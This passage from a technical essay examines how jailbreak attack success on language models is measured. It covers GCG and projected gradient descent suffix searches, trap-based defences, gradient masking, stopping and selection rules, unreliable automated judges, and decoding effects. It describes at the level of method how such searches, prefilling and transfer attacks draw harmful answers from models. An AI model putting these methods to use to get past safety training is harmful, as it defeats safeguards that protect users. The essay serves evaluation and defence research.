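- The fourth makes a harmless answer without refusal phrases more likely than the target prefix when a trap is present, so an attack that checks only for refusals stops too early.

As printed, the first two terms have opposite effects on the trap suffix, and these cancel while the first term is active. The remaining effect is to raise the loss on ordinary suffixes, so the training may make the target prefix less likely in general, as well as creating local minima.

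In one test, the attacker knew all the traps and ran GCG for longer on a defended Qwen model from 2024. The average loss fell from 1.190 after 1,000 steps to 1.070 after 2,000 and 0.952 after 4,000, but no attack succeeded.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems for the claim that a low loss can be harmless, because 0.952 isn't especially low. If 0.952 is the total loss over the prefix, the prefix has an average probability of at least 0.39, which isn't enough to guarantee that greedy decoding reproduces it. If it is the average loss per token, a ten-token prefix would typically have a probability of less than one in 10,000. The model would then almost never write the prefix, so we would learn nothing from the test about what the model writes after it.

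The budget was also smaller than 4,000 steps would normally provide. Du and colleagues list 64 candidates per step for GCG, compared with 512 in the original attack. If the longer runs also used 64, each tested 256,000 candidates in total, the same number as an ordinary 500-step run of the original attack.

The experiments also do not establish that the traps caused the failures. GCG succeeded on 16% of 25 requests without the defence and 0% with it. The rate stayed at 0% when Du and colleagues removed any one of the four terms, and in every test where they removed two. Several kinds of fine-tuning were evidently enough to stop this attack.

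Their main success rates also leave out harmful answers obtained with suffixes that contain a trap, because a defender could trace those. Across five attacks, three models and 100 requests each, the defended models gave 124 harmful answers, of which 109 were traceable. One attack designed to transfer between models produced 91 harmful answers in 300 attempts, yet its reported success rate is zero. For GCG, the defence reduced the number of harmful answers from 106 to nine in 300 attempts, so it made this attack much less effective.

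### Robust, or only hard to search

Researchers found a similar problem, known as gradient masking, with image classifiers. Some defences made the gradient useless but left the classifier as easy to fool as before.

Suppose a classifier labels an image by the sign of a score $z$, and an attacker uses gradient ascent on $1/(1+e^{-z})$. A defence that multiplies $z$ by 100 changes none of the labels, but at $z = -0.5$ it reduces the slope from about 0.24 to about $2 \times 10^{-20}$, so a gradient search starting there barely moves. That starting point would qualify as approximately stationary under a convergence theorem. An attacker who divides the score by 100, or searches without gradients, can still find all the images that fooled the original classifier.

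GCG is less exposed to this because it computes the exact loss of each candidate and uses the gradient only to make its shortlist. A defence can still mislead it by changing the loss or weakening the link between loss and harm. On the undefended Llama 3, Geisler and colleagues tested a search that replaced the gradient with random swaps but used their judge-based objective to choose among the candidates. It clearly outperformed ordinary GCG, so changing the objective helped more than removing the gradient hurt.

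Changing the search and the objective separately can help distinguish real robustness from a misled search. If success stays low with random swaps, readable prompts and a judge-based objective, robustness becomes a more plausible explanation. R2D2 fails this test outright, and circuit breakers lose much of their apparent strength. *TrapSuffix* does better on the random-search part of the test. A search that used no gradients got harmful answers on 256 of 300 attempts against the undefended models and 15 of 300 against the defended ones, so the defence doesn't work only by making gradients less useful.

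Prefilling needs no search. If a model resists GCG but complies after prefilling, its safety depends on attackers failing to make the prefix likely. If it also refuses after prefilling, as Llama 2 mostly did after recovery training, then training has changed how the model continues from the prefix. However, prefilling can't replace a suffix attack, because it doesn't test whether the suffix might interfere with the refusal.

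Another check is to compare the search's result with suffixes of the same length from other methods. If one of them has a lower loss on the defended model, the search must have missed it. Du and colleagues tried suffixes from the undefended models on the defended versions and reported a success rate of zero. This is only weak evidence of robustness, because a suffix tuned closely to one set of weights may stop working after even a harmless change to them.

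All these checks are more informative when experimenters report the final loss, the prefix's probability and the judged success for each request, because these figures help distinguish a failed search from a harmless continuation.

### What the 2026 evaluations cover

Many of the 2026 evaluations still use old models. *TAO-Attack* (2026) reports that an improved gradient search succeeded on 92% of requests to Llama 2 and 100% of requests to an early Mistral model under a stricter test than usual. On Qwen 2.5, from 2024, the search needed an average of only 21 steps.

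GCG does worse on somewhat newer models. In *Sockpuppetting* (2026), it succeeded about as often as a prompt-only baseline on both Gemma and Llama 3.1. *Sockpuppetting* suggests that newer models may have been trained against well-known attacks, but also that its own version of GCG stopped early and may have been weak. It lists published GCG success rates on Llama 2 ranging from 23.7% to 88%, so a single low result on a newer model is hard to interpret.

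*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that transferred GCG suffixes succeeded on a single attempt 26.7% of the time on Llama 3, 12.7% on GPT-4o and 1.3% on Claude Sonnet 4. Outsiders don't have the weights of GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, so they can't run a gradient search on those models. A low success rate on either may mean that the model is robust, that the suffix doesn't transfer, or both.

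Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, compare loss and attack success at different depths of the same model. They attached small modules that let Llama 3 produce its answer after 15, 18 or 21 of its 32 layers, then ran GCG for 150 steps at each depth. From layer 15 to full depth, the final loss fell by about two thirds and the success rate on HarmBench rose from 4% to 28%. On Llama 2, where the losses differed less, the success rate rose only from 36% to 44%.

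Loss and success therefore moved together, but capability also changed. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, Llama 3 answered 62% of questions correctly at full depth and 31% at layer 15. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. Some of the apparent robustness at layer 15 may be an inability to write a useful answer.

Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison included a 2026 model, Gemma 4, but without judged answers it can't show how well a low loss predicts a successful attack on that model.

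Reasoning models add a further difficulty, because they write a stretch of reasoning, $z$, before the answer begins. The probability that the answer opens with the target prefix is

$$P(\text{prefix} \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\,P(\text{prefix} \mid x, z).$$

The sum over reasoning texts, like the sum over all harmful answers, has far too many terms to compute. An attacker could fix one reasoning text and add it to the target, but any single long text is extremely unlikely. If the attacker instead placed the prefix immediately after the prompt, the loss would measure how likely the model is to skip its reasoning. Sampling reasoning texts gives an estimate of the sum, but the gradients are then noisy, and changing the suffix changes which texts the model is likely to write.

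Published results on using gradient-based search to get harmful answers from reasoning models are hard to find. Sabbaghi and colleagues attacked o1-preview, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2024, but they used readable prompts optimised on other models without gradients. They succeeded on 10% to 14% of requests when they used only the best prompt from a single source model, and on 56% when they optimised the average loss of three models and tried every prompt the search produced.

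## When to stop, which prompt to return and how success is counted

Any search produces hundreds or thousands of prompts, and experimenters have to decide when to end it, which prompts to test and which answers to count as successes. Each decision can change the success rate, and a convergence theorem doesn't determine any of them. For example, Sabbaghi and colleagues tried every prompt that a search had produced on o1-preview, which gives an attack many more chances than trying only the best one.

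### Five stopping rules

| Stop when | What the experimenter then knows | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A stationarity measure is small | Small changes to the relaxed prompt would barely lower the loss | The loss may be high |
| The loss levels off | Recent steps made little progress | The search may have stalled near a vertex |
| The budget runs out | The search has used its allowance | A working suffix may have been a few steps away |
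| Greedy decoding produces the target prefix | The answer begins as planned | The model may go on to refuse |
| A judge accepts an answer | This judge called this answer harmful | The judge may be mistaken |

If a convergence theorem covers a search, the stationarity measure will eventually fall below any positive threshold and the loss will level off. No theorem guarantees that the search will find a prompt that makes the model produce the target prefix or a response the judge counts as a success, so a program that waits for either also needs a limit on how long it runs.

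Biswas and colleagues set their fixed budget by when the loss usually levelled off. In their 2025 experiments with projected gradient descent, Geisler and colleagues restarted the search after 100 steps without a better prompt. It resumed from the best prompt so far or, half the time, from tokens that had worked on another request.

Stopping at a judge's first positive verdict saves computation, but a false positive also ends the search. *TrapSuffix* exploits this weakness in attacks that check only for refusals.

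### The Frank–Wolfe gap

On the simplex, a convenient stationarity measure is the Frank–Wolfe gap, named after the mathematicians Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe. If position $i$ has weight $p_{ij}$ on token $j$, and $g_{ij}$ is the partial derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, the gap is

$$G = \sum_i \Big(\sum_j p_{ij}\,g_{ij} - \min_j g_{ij}\Big).$$

For each position, the gap is the weighted mean of the partial derivatives minus the smallest one. It estimates, to first order, how much the loss would fall if the position moved all its weight to the token with the smallest derivative. It is never negative, because a mean can't be below the minimum. It is zero exactly when every token with positive weight has the smallest derivative in its row, which is the condition for a stationary prompt.

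The stationary row from the earlier example, with weights 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and derivatives 2, 2 and 5, has a gap of 0. If the third derivative is −1 instead, the gap is 3, so checking the gap exposes a spurious stationary point that checking the length of the steps would miss.

For a convex loss, the gap also bounds how far the loss is above its minimum. A convex graph never goes below any of its tangents, so no prompt can have a loss below $F(X) - G$. The target loss isn't convex, so the gap is of little use for judging whether a prompt is good.

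Suppose a row has two tokens, $p$ is the weight on the second, and the loss is $10 + p - 11p^2$. At $p = 0$ the loss rises as $p$ increases, so the gap is 0 and the search has converged. But the loss there is 10, which gives the target prefix a probability of about 1 in 22,000, while choosing the second token ($p = 1$) gives a loss of 0.

Now let the loss be $0.05 - 2p + 20p^2$. At $p = 0$ the gap is 2, but the loss is 0.05, so the prefix has probability 0.95. If the model usually complies after that prefix, this is a successful attack with a large gap. Extrapolating from the gradient gives a drop of 2, but the loss can't fall by more than 0.05, and swapping to the second token would raise it to 18.05.

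When the prompt consists of actual tokens, each position adds to the gap the largest drop in loss that GCG's gradient predicts for a swap there. A large gap may therefore mean only that the gradient predicts the effects of swaps poorly.

Researchers who train image classifiers to resist attacks have used the same gap, under the name "first-order stationary condition", to measure how fully an attack has converged. An image attack may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, so the allowed inputs form a box. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss the attacker wants to raise and $d$ is the current change to the image, the gap is $\epsilon\|g\|_1 - g\cdot d$. The loss is closer to the attacker's real goal in this setting than in prompt search. With ten classes, a loss above $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ on the correct label guarantees a wrong answer, because some other label must be more probable. However,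 a small gap doesn't guarantee a high loss, even for image attacks.

### Choosing a prompt from the run

Ending a search doesn't determine which of its prompts the attacker will use. Here are three prompts from an invented run of 500 steps:

| Step | Discrete loss | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 140 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 500 | 0.30 | 20% |

The last prompt comes from step 500, the prompt with the lowest loss from step 140, and the prompt an accurate judge would prefer from step 60. A theorem about the limit applies to none of them, because replacing the first 500 prompts of an endless run with any others would leave its limit unchanged. The standard convergence rate does apply to a finite run, but it bounds the smallest gradient found so far, which may belong to a fourth prompt.

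If every step lowers the relaxed loss, the last relaxed prompt has the lowest relaxed loss. Rounding can change how the prompts rank, so Biswas and colleagues return the suffix with the lowest discrete loss. Geisler and colleagues did the same in 2024 with projected gradient descent.

The final count considers only the greedy answer, and the 2025 judge-based version of GCG uses a rule closer to that count. Once the greedy answer is harmful, the search rejects any swap that would make it harmless. It finally returns the suffix that scores best on a version of the objective that gives the greedy answer extra weight.

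### Testing every candidate

In a 2024 experiment, Liao and Sun measured how many working suffixes the usual choice misses. They ran GCG on 30 requests with 256 candidates per step, for 1,000 steps on Llama 2 and 500 on Vicuna. They then tested every candidate on the model and counted a request as a success if any candidate worked. A candidate worked if the model's answer contained no refusal phrase and its automated harm score was high enough.

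On Llama 2, the success rate rose from 20% (6 requests) with the lowest-loss suffix to 76.7% (23 requests) with all the candidates. On Vicuna, it rose from 93.3% to 100%.

Liao and Sun's counts suggest that choosing the suffix with the lowest loss is far better than choosing one at random, although they conclude that loss is a poor basis for the choice. For the Llama 2 requests on which any suffix worked, an average of about 12,300 suffixes worked, out of at most 256,000. A suffix chosen at random would therefore have succeeded on roughly 4% of all 30 requests, or slightly more if many candidates were duplicates, compared with 20% for the lowest-loss suffix. On Vicuna the figures are about 36% and 93.3%.

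The comparison also changes the number of attempts, from one per request to as many as 256,000. An attacker who could send only one prompt wouldn't achieve 76.7%, because finding a working suffix requires generating and judging all those answers. A fairer test of the loss would give each selection rule the same number of attempts, for example by comparing the ten lowest-loss suffixes with ten random ones. Xiao and colleagues' comparison of two rules for choosing a shared suffix comes closer, because each rule selected only one suffix.

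Liao and Sun also optimised one shared suffix on 25 other requests and kept only the lowest-loss suffix from each step. Testing all the kept suffixes, with at most 1,000 attempts per request, raised the success rate on Llama 2 from 23% to 83.3%.

### More attempts, more false positives

Each extra answer is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. Suppose that a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless answers and that its errors are independent. If all 100 candidates for a request have failed, the probability that the judge accepts at least one of them is

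$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

With 256,000 failed candidates, a false-positive rate of one in a million would still produce a false success 23% of the time.

Real errors are rarely independent. If all 100 candidates lead to the same answer, the judge makes the same decision each time, and the probability stays at 1%. Normally it will be between 1% and 63%, depending on how much the answers vary.

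An experiment in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows how difficult such results are to interpret. The researchers sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests with no attack. With one answer per request, none of their three evaluation methods counted any successes. When they sampled 100 answers per request, a check for refusal phrases counted a success on all 50 requests, and a Qwen3 model, which scored how specific and convincing the answers were, counted a success on 25.

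If every answer has a 0.7% chance of passing, half the requests would succeed within 100 answers. A judge with a false-positive rate of 0.7% could therefore report a 50% success rate for a model that never complied. Nguyen and colleagues found incoherent and unrelated text among the answers, but they also take the result as a sign that repeated sampling can expose unsafe behaviour. Only human labels on the accepted answers could establish how many were harmful.

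### How judges compare with people

A judge's precision is the share of the answers it accepts that are really harmful, and its recall is the share of harmful answers that it accepts. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both for four judges, using 596 answers that people had labelled. The first judge is a classifier trained to judge answers by the makers of HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The other three are small chat models instructed to act as judges.

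| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi 3.5 mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion parameters | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The last column follows from Gao's other figures. People labeled about 45% of these answers harmful, while the judges' labels would have given success rates from 3% to 53%. Gao didn't tune the chat models' instructions, so better wording might raise their recall.

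If both figures are known, one can recover the true rate:

$$\text{true rate} = \text{reported rate} \times \frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}.$$

Gao recommends multiplying by precision alone. This works well for the classifier, because its recall is close to 1, and gives a corrected figure of 44%. For Phi, the same correction lowers 36% to 29%, which is further from the true figure. Gao notes that correcting for precision doesn't fix low recall.

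Precision also depends on how common harmful answers are. The HarmBench classifier wrongly labelled about 16% of the harmless answers in Gao's sample as harmful. If only 5% of an attack's answers were harmful, the same error rates would give a precision of about 24%. A precision measured on one set of answers may therefore be badly wrong for another attack.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found precision of about this level. They ran five attacks on four open models, collected answers that one automated judge had accepted, and asked people to label 6,642 of them. The labelers called 1,437 harmful, or 22%. (The paper gives this share as 78%, which contradicts its own counts.) They counted an answer as harmful if the model complied, even if its instructions wouldn't have worked.

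Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, and on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. One was the HarmBench classifier, which had been right about 90% of Gao's answers. The new sample was much harder because it contained only answers that another judge had labelled harmful, rightly or wrongly, which excluded most of the obvious refusals. It is still the right kind of sample for checking reported successes.

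The errors were large enough to change the ranking of the attacks. Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to the request and samples up to 10,000 answers, had the highest raw success rate in one comparison but the lowest after correction for precision. People also didn't consistently rate accepted answers from later in a search as more harmful than earlier ones.

### A separate judge for the final count

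A simple remedy is to use one judge to guide the search or choose the answer, and another to count successes. In the example with 100 failed candidates, the first judge wrongly accepts at least one 63% of the time. If the second judge also has a 1% false-positive rate and its errors are independent of the first judge's, a false success is counted only 0.6% of the time. If the second judge repeats half of the first judge's mistakes, the figure is about 32%.

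Judges seem to share mistakes. When Schwinn and colleagues looked at answers that all the other judges got wrong, the remaining judge's accuracy fell from above 50% to 30% or less in three cases. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously on verdicts that people disagreed with. Requiring two judges to agree, as Biswas and colleagues do, removes only the mistakes that the judges don't share.

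Geisler and colleagues' 2025 tests of projected gradient descent used one classifier to guide the search and another to count successes. On Gemma 1.1, the judge-based objective raised the success rate from 54% to 84%, so the gain wasn't limited to the classifier that guided the search. Both classifiers came from HarmBench, however, and may have similar weaknesses.

Schwinn and colleagues also recommend collecting several accepted answers for each request. If precision is 22% and errors are independent, the chance that at least one accepted answer is actually harmful rises from 22% with one answer to about 92% with ten. People can also label the final answers by hand. A search may generate thousands of answers per request, but if an experiment returns one suffix for each of 200 requests, people need to read only 200 answers.

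### One method, 87% and 29.5%

Projected gradient descent succeeded on 87% of requests to Vicuna in its original 2024 paper, but on 29.5% when Biswas and colleagues rebuilt it. The stricter judges are an obvious explanation for the drop, but many other things changed too. A third experiment, by Geisler and colleagues in 2025, helps separate the effect of the judges from that of the other changes. All three runs in the table minimised the usual target loss.

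| | Original, 2024 | Geisler and colleagues, 2025 | Biswas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna version | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Requests | 100, from AdvBench | 200, from HarmBench | 50 from each of four collections |
| Tokens the search could change | Suffix of variable length | 25 before the request and 25 after | Suffix of 20 |
| Step size | 0.11, according to the 2025 paper | 0.11 | 0.01 |
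| Budget | 60 seconds per request, about 1,700 steps | 5,000 steps | Same number of epochs as the other attacks; number not given |
| Judge | Refusal phrases | HarmBench classifier | Two automated judges |
| Success rate | 87% | 87% | 29.5% |

The original method's settings were tuned on Vicuna 1.3, using 50 of the 100 benchmark requests. Its code hadn't been published, so Biswas and colleagues rebuilt it from the paper's description. The original restarted after a plateau and limited how far each row could blend tokens, and the rebuilt version may handle either differently. The judging in the rebuilt test is also hard to reproduce. Biswas and colleagues give the threshold for one of the two scores as 0 in one sentence and 5.0 in the next, so it isn't clear whether an answer that scored 3 would count as a success.

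The 2025 result rules out the newer Vicuna and the trained classifier as simple explanations for the gap, because it used both and the success rate was still 87%. The choice of requests doesn't explain the gap either. The rebuilt version succeeded on 13 of its 50 AdvBench requests (26%) and 10 of its 50 HarmBench requests (20%).

GCG shows a similar difference on Vicuna 1.5, succeeding on 86% of requests in the 2025 paper and 25.5% in the tests by Biswas and colleagues. The smaller step size and other changes to projected gradient descent can't explain GCG's lower result, so something common to both attacks, such as the budget or the judges, probably contributed.

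A change of judge alone could produce a difference this large. Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG on Vicuna and scored the answers in three ways. The success rate was 90% by checking for refusal phrases, 36% with a trained classifier and 34% with the Qwen3 judge. But a judge that reads the answers doesn't always give a low figure, since Geisler and colleagues obtained 87% with the HarmBench classifier. Scoring the same saved answers with both sets of judges would settle how much the judges matter here.

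### Greedy and sampled answers

Biswas et al. and Geisler et al. both score the greedy answer. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (2025) notes that nearly all attack research does this, but that deployed models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities.

Suppose the first token decides whether the model complies. If a compliant first token has a probability of 0.51 on every request and a refusal has 0.49, the success rate is 100% with greedy decoding and 51% with one sampled answer. If the probabilities are swapped, the greedy rate falls to 0%, but one sampled answer still succeeds 49% of the time, and at least one of ten succeeds 99.9% of the time. A tiny change in the model can therefore move the greedy rate between 100% and 0%.

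The sampling method matters too. Top-p sampling keeps the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches $p$, while top-k sampling always keeps the $k$ most probable. If a refusal word has a probability of 0.95, top-p sampling with $p = 0.9$ keeps only that word. Top-k sampling with $k = 5$ also keeps four unlikely alternatives, one of which may begin a harmful answer. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* searched for harmful answers that Llama 3.1 could produce under each method. With top-k sampling, it found them for more than 90% of requests at every $k$ tested, a higher rate than with top-p. These results show that such answers exist, but not how often an ordinary user would see one.

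Measured success also rises with the number of sampled answers. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that much of the increase came from the first few extra samples. The size of the increase depends on how the chance of success varies between requests. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer 10% of the time on average. The first always complies with ten of 100 requests and never with the rest, while the second complies with every request 10% of the time. After 50 answers per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer is still 10% for the first model but about 99.5% for the second.

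Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, saw this kind of change within a single experiment. They varied the temperature, which controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens. The average success rate for one answer hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the chances of success on individual requests became much more varied. They liken comparing a one-answer rate with a best-of-many rate to comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another.

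Attacks can rank differently depending on how many answers each may generate. Nguyen and colleagues compared an attack that rewords the request with one that wraps it in a story. The rewording attack led by 32 percentage points when it could generate up to 25 answers and the story attack only one. It trailed by 50 points when each could generate at most five. In the second test, the rewording attack also ran one search instead of five in parallel, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

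### What a comparable report discloses

Another team can compare its results fairly only if the original report includes these details:

- **The target and the requests.** This means the exact model version, any hidden instructions, the list of requests and the success rate without an attack. On Vicuna, the Qwen3 judge used by Nguyen and colleagues accepted answers to 17 of 50 requests with GCG and 12 of 50 with no attack. That difference of five requests is too small to establish much.
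- **The search.** The report should specify which tokens could change, the loss, the settings, and whether the experimenters tuned them on the test requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) argues for publishing results across several settings. With the attack PAIR on a Mistral model, the best of three instruction templates succeeded on 69% of requests, but at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. The higher figure also allows more attempts.
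- **The budget.** Steps alone don't make two methods comparable, because one step of GCG takes hundreds of model evaluations. Time, hardware, model calls and judge calls are all needed.
- **Stopping and selection.** The report should give the stopping rule, the rule for choosing a prompt, and the number of prompts and answers per request that could count as a success.
- **Decoding.** The sampling method, temperature and maximum answer length affect both what the model writes and how much of it the judge sees.
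- **The judges.** The report should name the judge used in the search and the one used for the final count, with its threshold. It should also give the final judge's precision and recall on human-labelled answers from the same attack, including some that the judge rejected. Labelling only the accepted answers reveals precision but not recall.

If experimenters can safely share their saved answers, another team can apply a different judge to them without repeating the search. That team can then measure how much of a difference in success rates comes from the judge alone.
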